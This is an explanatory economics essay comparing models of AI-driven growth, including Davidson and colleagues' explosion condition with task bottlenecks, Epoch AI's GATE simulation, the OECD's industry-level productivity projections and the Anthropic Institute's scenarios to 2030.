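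The 2025 slides include a short appendix on two kinds of goods, but it fixes each good's weight in the economy, which is the σ = 1 case. In this case, long-run growth is an average of the two fields' returns to research, multiplied by population growth. A good with high returns to research keeps its weight however cheap it becomes. The fixed-weight assumption fits computing's share of US value added since 1985 fairly well, though the fit depended on new uses for computers continuing to appear.

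General research has the same problem on a smaller scale. The returns of 0.32 are an average for the economy, and the model uses one automation share for all fields, from materials science to clinical medicine. It would have to combine a tenfold speed-up in drug design and no change in clinical trials into a single number.

### When people's tasks hold back AI's

The April 2025 slides listed bottlenecks first among the model's omissions. The May 2026 paper keeps essentially the same explosion condition but adds simulated dates and a treatment of complementary tasks, where σ is below 1. The new result, according to the abstract, is that bottlenecks do not overturn the explosion if automation advances fast enough. This speed requirement is very demanding for most of the economy.

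When σ between tasks is 1, output becomes infinite in six years. With the same automation shares but σ = 0.5, output ends up about 17% higher than it would have been. The ceiling from the first section applies at the lower σ, so with AI's share of tasks at 5% everywhere outside software, even unlimited AI labour can raise effective labour by a factor of no more than 0.95⁻², or 11%. This raises output by 11% through production and by another 5 or 6% through higher TFP from general research. The last part of the gain takes decades to arrive.

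Explosive growth requires the ceiling itself to keep rising, as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that, in each sector, the ratio of tasks AI can't do to tasks it can do must fall at least this fast:

$$-\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{1-f}{f}=(1-\sigma)\,(g_Z-g_L)$$

Here $g_Z$ is the growth rate of AI labour and $g_L$ that of human labour. Aghion and colleagues found the same balance for capital's share of income. When automation proceeds at exactly this pace, AI's share of the sector's labour costs stays constant, and that share replaces $f$ in the explosion condition. If automation is slower, the share shrinks and so does the sector's contribution to the score.

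At σ = 0.5, the ratio has to fall at half the rate at which AI labour grows relative to people. Suppose AI labour keeps growing tenfold a year, as it roughly has since 2022, while the number of people stays the same. The ratio must then fall by a factor of √10, or 3.2, every year. A sector where AI does 5% of tasks starts with a ratio of 95/5, or 19. After a year it has to be 6, which means AI does 14% of tasks. After six years it has to be 0.019:

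| Years | AI labour (start = 1) | Share of tasks AI must do, σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 2 | 100 | 14% | 34% | 57% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 34% | 84% | 97% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 98% | 99.9% |

This assumes that AI labour doesn't accelerate. In an explosion it would, and automation would have to accelerate with it.

AI research might be automated at such a pace. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, using the length of task that models can complete and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the length models can complete automates about 60% of the remaining work. If that length keeps growing as fast as it did after 2023, the human share of AI research tasks would shrink at a continuous rate of about 2.5 a year. The estimate assumes that a task's length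 determines how hard it is for AI, and most of the underlying tasks are software problems with checkable answers, but the rate is comfortably above the roughly 1.15 required at σ = 0.5.

There are no comparable measurements for other fields, but past automation appears to have been much slower than the table requires. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate that machines' share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On these estimates, the ratio of human to automated tasks fell by about 3% a year, while the table requires a rate almost forty times as high. At σ = 0.5, a fall of 3% a year would keep up with AI labour only if AI labour grew by 6% a year.

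AI may well spread faster than earlier machines did, because a single model can learn many kinds of work, and office jobs could be automated quickly. But general research includes running clinical trials and building test reactors. For these fields to go from 5% to 98% automated in six years, AI would have to run hospitals' trials and construction sites almost by itself. Even then, automation wouldn't shorten the wait for patients' results.

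AI itself can improve explosively even if some slow fields don't keep pace. Software research scores 1 if AI does all of it, and a constant contribution from chip research is then enough to push the score past the threshold. But AI raises output only through production and general research. If automation stalls in both, computing can improve without limit while output approaches its ceiling.

That ceiling depends heavily on where automation stalls. If it stalls at 5% of production tasks, it adds 11% to output through production, as above. If it stalls at half of them, effective labour could rise fourfold at σ = 0.5, and so could output once the economy had built enough machines and buildings. That would be the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution, though not explosive in the model's sense. Its timing would depend much more on robots and construction than on software.

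Davidson and colleagues accept much of this. In the column, they call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI, cite Jones and Tonetti on how bottlenecks dampen growth, and describe their own result as "a statement about possibility". (Korinek has since joined Anthropic. According to the column, the research predates this.) Chan and colleagues cite the model as evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they will hold back progress.

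The slides end with the question of why automating agriculture didn't set off explosive growth, even though tractors produced more food, which supported more people who could design better tractors. Part of the answer in the slides is that returns to research are much higher in software and chips. This is a good reason to expect a stronger feedback loop within computing, but it doesn't show that the loop will speed up growth in the rest of the economy. For that to happen, the automation of laboratories, hospitals and building sites would have to speed up far more than anyone has yet measured.

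## Faster computing research with automated production in Epoch AI's GATE model

By letting AI take over ordinary production work, computing research could also raise growth without any progress in biology, energy or manufacturing research. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation model from the research institute Epoch AI, includes only this route. It models research on software and computer chips, holds all other technology fixed, and lets AI raise output by doing tasks that people do now. With the default settings, the simulated world economy grows 23% in 2027.

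### From chips to automated work

In the model, a single planner divides each year's world output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the split that gives the average household the best lifetime consumption and, by default, knows in advance how much computing power AI needs for every task.

Spending on chips buys computing power, at a cost that rises steeply if the stock expands quickly. About 30% of the stock wears out each year. Chip research raises the number of calculations a dollar buys, and software research raises what each calculation achieves. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only new ones. If $A$ is the efficiency of software or chips and $I$ is research spending, progress follows

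$$g_A=\theta\,I^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}\times\frac{\log A_{\max}-\log A}{\log A_{\max}-\log A_0}$$

where θ is a constant that matches today's rate of progress. The fraction slows growth as efficiency approaches its limit, $A_{\max}$. For software the default limit is 10,000 times the 2025 level, so by the time software is 100 times as efficient, this fraction has fallen to a half.

In GATE, the research input is money, not labour. Research speeds up only because the planner spends more on it. AI doesn't work as a researcher, even in computing, and doesn't increase how much research each dollar buys.

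The planner also splits computing power between training AI and running it. Training determines $f$, the fraction of tasks AI can do. With the default values, $f$ stays at 10% until training compute, adjusted for better software, has grown about 230-fold from its 2025 level. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task.

Running AI supplies labour. If $L_i$ people and AI equivalent to $N_i$ people work on task $i$, output is

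$$Y=\bar A\,K^{0.35}E^{0.65},\qquad E=\left[\int_0^1 (L_i+N_i)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,di\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $E$ is effective labour, and σ applies between labour tasks. $N_i$ is zero for tasks AI can't do. Higher output then pays for more chips and more research.

The term $\bar A$ is total factor productivity outside computing. It stays constant, neither responding to AI nor continuing its usual slow growth. Users can switch on three options. One lowers the returns to software and chip research, one makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever do, and one stops workers from leaving the tasks AI takes over. None of them lets technology outside computing respond to AI. The *GATE* paper explains that such a response would often make growth explosive, which is hard to combine with a household that plans over its whole future.

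GATE therefore can't show whether faster computing research speeds up research in other fields. Epoch AI's launch article, *GATE* (2025), says that leaving out other technology makes the model's growth too slow, but that letting AI replace people at every task without robots or other equipment makes it too fast.

### The main parameters

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between labour tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 | Estimates of σ between capital and labour |
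| Training compute at which AI can do every task (operations) | 10^36.5 | 10^33–10^41 | Comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5–20% | Mainly computing's past share of world output |
| Stretch over which automation rises, as a share of the powers of ten between 2025 training and full automation | 55% | 40–80% | Weak evidence, by the paper's own account |
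| Limit to software efficiency (2025 = 1) | 10,000 | 50–10^8 | Very rough arguments |

The estimates behind σ in GATE measure how easily machines replace labour, but GATE uses them for substitution between labour tasks and sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to 1. Jones and Tonetti treat similar estimates as upper limits and use a value of 0.3.

The paper and Epoch AI's online documentation also give different returns to research spending. The paper's λ and β imply returns of 0.44 for software and 1.8 for chips, while the documentation lists 1.25 and 5.2 with the same λ. Ignoring the limit, a tenfold rise in software research spending would eventually improve software 2.7-fold with the lower figure and 18-fold with the higher one. Epoch AI names these returns among the parameters that matter most, along with the two that link training compute to automation.

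### Why growth accelerates so early

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, takes about 50–70%. (Theirs is a looser meaning of the word than infinite output at a fixed date.)

The speed of automation explains much of this. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises from 10% to 30% in two years, AI labour is plentiful in all those tasks, and displaced workers move to the remaining ones. Effective labour rises by a factor of $(0.9/0.7)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$, or 1.9. Output rises by 51%, or 23% a year, even without new buildings or machines. If the same change took ten years, it would add only about 4% a year.

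Automation is fast in the simulation because the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Major AI firms actually spent about $200 billion in 2024, by the paper's estimate. Potlogea and Ho interpret the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, which could eventually do work that now earns about $50 trillion a year. They also accept that investors may be considering something the model leaves out. The world didn't make the simulated investment, so the simulated dates no longer apply. Potlogea and Ho considered 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

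Stronger bottlenecks slow this growth but don't stop it. In the two-year example, growth falls from 23% to about 12% a year at σ = 0.3, and to 13% if σ stays at 0.61 but workers can't change tasks. The next table gives the most that unlimited AI labour could multiply effective labour, compared with people doing every task:

| Tasks AI can do | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers can't move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
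|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 | 27 |

With all three options switched on, Potlogea and Ho still find growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. However, the option for investor uncertainty changes only investors' expectations. In their version, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, but it always continues to 100%. Users can instead cap automation below 100%. If it stopped at 80%, growth would eventually fade, but only after effective labour had increased by as much as 60-fold.

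Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than sceptics think. A commenter on *On not feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that GATE by construction excludes the Baumol effects that growth economists have in mind. The objection is largely right, because although GATE has bottlenecks between labour tasks, it has only one final good, like the Davidson model, which rules out the Baumol effect between goods. The paper lists complementarity between goods as a possible extension that could strengthen Baumol effects.

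The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praises its treatment of chips and software but calls the fixed σ a significant limitation. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if σ differs greatly across the economy or changes over time, as it might if AI first helps experienced workers and later replaces them.

Epoch AI also warns that GATE is "likely to make poor predictions" close to and after full automation. Training is valuable in the model mainly because it lets AI take over more human tasks, so the planner stops training AI once no such tasks are left. In reality, better AI could do valuable work that no person can do. The warning weakens one of the model's most striking results, because with all three options on, growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

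### The case for broad automation over research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, two of GATE's contributors, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argue that production work is important. They agree that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim that automating everything else would add more.

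Erdil and Barnett's historical estimate starts from US labour productivity, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. TFP growth accounted for 0.8 points of that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to privately funded research, and Erdil and Barnett use a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens to attribute a similar amount to public research. Private and public research together therefore account for about 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth. More capital per worker explains around half of labour productivity growth, and the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

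This accounting understates research's long-run contribution because it attributes to capital the extra investment that follows TFP growth. With capital's share at 0.35, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually produce about 0.6 points of labour productivity growth, or nearly a third of the total.

A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett estimate is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, its effect would be about 0.3%, half that of labour.

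They expect research jobs to be hard to automate as well. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and running laboratory equipment. AI that could do all these tasks could also do most other jobs, so they expect mass automation of ordinary work to come before a large acceleration in science. They doubt that software research could accelerate for long by itself, because it also needs computing power for experiments.

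GATE can't test this argument. It sets the contribution of research outside computing to zero, so broad automation wins by assumption.

### Replies to Erdil and Barnett

Critics reply that research's past contribution to growth is a poor guide to the effects of a very large speed-up. Human researchers take decades to train, can work only limited hours, and have to wait for others to understand and adopt their results. AI could relax all these limits at once. If research in every field became ten times faster, its contribution would initially rise from 0.4 percentage points a year to 4, twice the overall growth rate of labour productivity since 1988.

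That burst would fade as research got harder. The eventual gains can be compared using the economy-wide returns to research of 0.32 from the Davidson model, and half that value if formal research caused only half of TFP growth:

| Change | Eventual rise in output if research caused all TFP growth | If it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| All research 10 times as fast | 3.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| All research 100 times as fast | 9.7-fold | 3.1-fold |

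Under GATE's assumptions, AI that could do half of all labour tasks would eventually multiply output by up to 5.8, more than any entry except the 9.7. At σ = 0.3, it would multiply output by at most 2.7, which is less than the gain from making research ten times faster if research caused all TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett's ranking therefore holds when speed-ups are moderate and bottlenecks between tasks are fairly weak, but not in general.

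Other critics expect AI research to be among the first jobs AI automates. AI researchers earn high salaries, so replacing them saves money even while AI is expensive to run. Researchers can try many ideas and keep the best, which suits a system that is sometimes brilliant but often wrong. AI companies also know the work well, have records of it to train on and face few rules about who must do it.

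The progress of AI agents described earlier supports this reply for AI research, but Erdil and Barnett's point still looks strong for medical scientists. "Research" is therefore too broad a category for either side's prediction.

### If only computing research accelerates

In GATE, speeding up computing research alone is enough to produce very fast growth, provided the gains reach production. Suppose AI already does 30% of tasks and spending on chips stays level. If software and chips keep improving at the model's 2025 rates, training compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, which adds about 5 percentage points to AI's share of tasks. With plentiful AI labour, output rises 13% that year before any new investment. If software and chips improve twice as fast, AI's share rises by about 10 points and output by 29%.

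Nearly all of that comes from the assumed link between training compute and automation. The paper sets the starting share of tasks that AI can do at 10%, based on computing's past share of world output, which was only about 0.1%. If AI stayed at 10% of tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise output by well under 1%, so faster computing research would matter little, however long it lasted. Under the assumed link, AI could also do nursing and construction without robots once training runs were big enough.

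Erdil and Barnett's view implies that cheaper computing would raise growth mainly through ordinary workplaces, and that many people would lose or change jobs before medicine or energy research sped up much. If their critics are right that AI research speeds up first, it could accelerate for years while most workplaces and other laboratories changed slowly. The critics' view fits late 2026 better, since AI research has measurably sped up while evidence for a wider productivity boom is still weak.

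## Uneven gains and shifting spending in the OECD's 65-industry projection

OECD economists have projected how AI will raise productivity in each industry. In their model, AI makes the production of goods and services more efficient but doesn't change the pace of research. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. Their 2026 paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 US industries and raises the upper figure to 0.9 points.

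### From faster tasks to more productive industries

An industry's gain over the decade is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{industry gain}=\text{gain on an exposed task}\times\text{share of tasks exposed}\times\text{share of firms using AI}$$

The main scenarios set the first number at 30%. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix* to the 2026 article reviews seven studies of workers using AI, which report an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three studies of coding. Those averages mix time savings with gains in output per hour. A worker who finishes a task in 40% less time can do 67% more tasks an hour, so time savings understate the rise in output. Converting every result to output per hour gives an average gain of 57%, or 41% without coding. The experiments ended by December 2023, so they don't measure the effects of today's agents.

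In other ways 30% may be too high. Researchers tend to run experiments on tasks that suit AI. The OECD economists also assume that AI saves both working time and capital, such as offices and computers. Daron Acemoglu, whose method they adapted, assumes it saves only labour. Labour earns about 60% of income, so his approach would cut each industry's gain by roughly two fifths.

The second number, exposure, is the share of an industry's tasks that AI could speed up significantly. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 50–80% in finance, IT, telecoms, publishing and professional services, and at about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range assumes the language models of 2023, and the high end adds software built around them.

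The third number is the share of firms that will use AI after ten years. The 2024 paper assumes either 23% or 40%, based on how electricity, computers and the internet spread. A finance industry with 80% exposure and 40% adoption gains 9.6% over the decade, or about 0.9% a year. A farming industry with 10% exposure and 23% adoption gains 0.7% over the decade.

An abstract from the American Economic Association conference session *AI and Productivity* (2026) gives a wider range, from 0.1 points in farming, fishing and mining to 3 points in IT, finance and professional services. It describes these gains as cumulative, but they are more likely to be yearly, because the whole economy could hardly gain 0.9 points every year if no industry gained more than 3% in ten years. However, 3 points a year compounds to 34% over ten years, more than the formula gives even for an industry where every firm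 uses AI for every task. The top of the range is therefore hard to reconcile with a 30% task gain, unless the abstract measures productivity from value added, which makes the same saving look larger.

Faster adoption probably explains most of the increase from 0.6 to 0.9 points. The G7 study adds a scenario in which AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did and reaches about 60% of US firms by 2034. That is 1.5 times the earlier 40%, and 0.9 is 1.5 times 0.6. (The 2024 paper also contains a figure of 0.9, but for labour productivity.)

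In the same study, AI adds 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2–0.8 points in Japan and Italy. The difference is partly due to industry mix, since the five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the US economy but only around 15% in Japan and Italy. By comparison, computers and the internet added about 1–1.5 points a year in the United States during the boom that began in the mid-1990s.

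### Three parts of the total

Filippucci, Gal and Schief's summary of *Miracle or Myth?* divides AI's effect on the whole economy into three parts. The direct effect is the sum of the industries' own gains, weighted by their shares of GDP. The input-output multiplier comes from cheaper supplies. If AI lowers the price of legal advice and IT support, a steelmaker that buys them has lower costs even if it never uses AI. The third part, the Baumol effect, is negative when spending shifts towards industries with small gains.

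The direct effect and the multiplier add up to Hulten's sum with Domar weights. US industries' sales total roughly 1.8 times GDP, so if every industry needed 1% fewer inputs of all kinds, including supplies, GDP would rise by about 1.8%. The direct effect would account for 1 percentage point of that and the multiplier for the other 0.8.

The Baumol effect depends on σ between industries' goods in final demand and on whether workers and capital can change industry. The appendix works this out in a simplified economy with one input and no trade between industries. If industry $i$ has a share $s_i$ of spending and its productivity rises by a multiple $G_i$, total output rises by

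$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=\Big[\sum_i s_i\,G_i^{\,x}\Big]^{1/x}$$

where $x=\sigma-1$ if workers can move freely and $x=1-1/\sigma$ if they can't move at all. The lower $x$ is, the more the total depends on the industries with the smallest gains. With free movement, $x$ can't go below −1, even if buyers refuse to substitute at all. Without movement it has no lower limit, and at σ = 0.1 it is already −9.

The numbers in the first two rows of this table are in the range of the OECD scenarios. The third row shows the kind of gap that might eventually open if research in one sector sped up greatly.

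| Productivity gains | Rise in output at σ = 1 | σ = 0.5, free movement | σ = 0.5, no movement | σ = 0.1, free movement | σ = 0.1, no movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% in a quarter of the economy, 4.8% elsewhere | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 20% in 15% of the economy, 1.4% elsewhere | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Tenfold in a tenth of the economy, none elsewhere | 26% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 1.2% |

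The Baumol effect hardly matters in the first row because the gains are small and fairly even. For small gains, the effect grows roughly with the square of the gap between industries. In the second row, it removes almost a third of the total, but only when σ is very low and workers and capital can't move. This agrees with the 2026 article's conclusion that the effect stays small if either σ is high enough or workers and capital can move freely. In the third row, the effect is large when σ is 0.5, even with free movement.

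Growth is higher when workers can move freely between industries, even though standard growth accounts count their movement from fast industries to slow ones as a loss. Those accounts hold prices fixed. If workers were kept in the fast industries, prices there would fall further, and the appendix proves that this would lower growth by more than keeping the workers there would raise it.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 slides, also titled *Miracle or Myth?*, include two further scenarios, both with very low σ between goods and no movement between industries. In one, AI doubles productivity on exposed tasks in the three most exposed industries but raises it by only 14% elsewhere. In the other, AI works with robots and also speeds up physical tasks. Total gains in the robot scenario are larger than in the main scenarios, partly because more of the economy benefits and partly because the gains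 are more even.

All these calculations measure the gaps that AI itself creates, but productivity already grows at different rates across industries. If AI mostly helps services whose productivity has barely grown for decades, it could narrow the total gap and weaken the existing Baumol effect. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) finds this in a model of Finland, where AI adds between 0.14 and 0.44 percentage points a year to GDP growth in scenarios that use existing productivity estimates. Productivity in construction and personal care would still grow slowly either way.

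### Evidence on σ between broad sectors

Nordhaus's US industry data imply a σ of roughly 0.75 between industries' outputs, and Baqaee and Farhi use 0.9 between goods in household consumption. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi showed in 2013 that estimates of σ depend heavily on how a sector's output is defined. With post-war US data, they estimated a σ of about 0.85 between the food, manufactured goods and services that households buy, but close to zero between the value added of farming, manufacturing and services.

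For example, under the first measure a restaurant meal is entirely a service, and people can fairly easily cook at home instead. Under the second, both the restaurant meal and the home-cooked one are part farming, part manufacturing and part service, so switching between them changes the mix of value added much less.

The higher estimate fits the OECD model better because the model separately tracks what each industry buys from the others. At σ = 0.85, the Baumol effect would be negligible for gains of the size the model projects. A model without those links, like the two-sector economy in the first section, arguably requires the value-added estimate, which would make its Baumol effect stronger than at σ = 0.5.

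Computers provide a rough check over a much wider productivity gap. The OECD slides report that TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. If prices alone had caused that fall, σ between its products and everything else would be about 0.9. New uses for computers raised the share, and competition from imports probably lowered it, so the true σ could be well above or below 0.9.

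None of these estimates covers a product that becomes hundreds of times cheaper within a few years. People might find many new uses for it, or they might quickly have all they want.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a shorter period but a much wider range of outcomes. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. It gives three scenarios but no probabilities for them. Without AI, GDP would grow 2% a year and TFP 1%.

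| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
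| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The core calculation is almost the same as the OECD's. AI raises TFP by approximately labour's share of income (60%) times the first three rows, with the gain in logarithms. For the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Each of the three assumptions is only 2.5 to 3 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but together they make the TFP gain about 20 times larger.

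GDP rises more than TFP because firms buy machines to do work that people used to do. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21% higher instead of 32%. Growth of 15% in one year also reflects how quickly firms adopt AI just before 2030, and it would fade once AI had taken over the work it could do.

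The model leaves out advances in robotics and assumes that AI doesn't directly affect the 38% of workers in jobs such as building, cleaning, cooking and driving. It has no separate industries or consumer goods. How much slowly improving work limits growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, partly based on an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. As thinking and office work gets cheaper, demand for other work rises. In the extreme scenario, wages end up 34% higher than without AI in the jobs it doesn't directly affect, and 11.5% lower in the jobs it does.

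Workers in this model also have trouble changing jobs. Firms lay people off, whereas the OECD's scenarios without movement keep everyone employed in their old industry. In the extreme scenario, almost 18% of workers from the affected occupations are unemployed by 2030. If their wages fell fast enough to prevent this, GDP would be 37% higher than without AI, so unemployment reduces the GDP gain by about 4 percentage points.

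The projection's division between affected and unaffected work favors a high estimate of AI's gains. The affected group includes nurses, teachers and laboratory scientists, who do a lot with their hands. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 80% of that group's work by 2030 without robots. If physical tasks limited AI to 50% of the group's work, the TFP gain would be well over a third smaller.

### How small and very large gains can both follow

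Research contributes very little to these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Research gets a share of GDP that rises slowly regardless of AI, so when AI raises GDP by about a third, it raises the research budget by the same proportion. With returns to research of 0.35, that increase would make the stock about 10% larger, but only after decades.

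Even a much larger research speed-up would take time to have its full effect on TFP. With Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide β of 3.1, and TFP otherwise growing 1% a year, doubling the pace of research in every field would raise TFP by about 8% in ten years. That is similar to the OECD's highest projection, but only a third of the eventual gain. A tenfold speed-up in every field would raise TFP by 48% in ten years, or about 4 percentage points a year.

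Anton Korinek co-wrote both these scenarios and the model in which output becomes infinite in about six years. The two are compatible because the explosive model calculates how much AI improves itself, while in the scenarios the authors set AI's capabilities for each year, so their assumptions already include any such feedback. They call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

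An economist could therefore accept the OECD's method and still expect much faster growth. If rapid AI research raised the gain on each task from 30% to 90%, while exposure and adoption stayed at the levels assumed in the 0.6-point estimate, AI would add about 1.7 points a year to TFP growth. To reach the growth rates of the extreme scenario, firms would also have to adopt AI much faster and use it for many more tasks. Better AI would probably encourage both, but hospitals and construction firms would still have to reorganise their work.

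Filippo Bontadini, Carol Corrado, Jonathan Haskel and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio combine the two routes in another paper from the American Economic Association session. Their model has an innovation sector that supplies new knowledge to the rest of the economy, and AI makes that sector more productive. They estimate that AI will eventually add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe. They attribute half of US labour productivity growth in 2017–2024 to software and software research, but much of that software had little to do with AI. Their forecast extends recent trends in investment and productivity, so it wouldn't capture a sudden jump in what AI can do for research.
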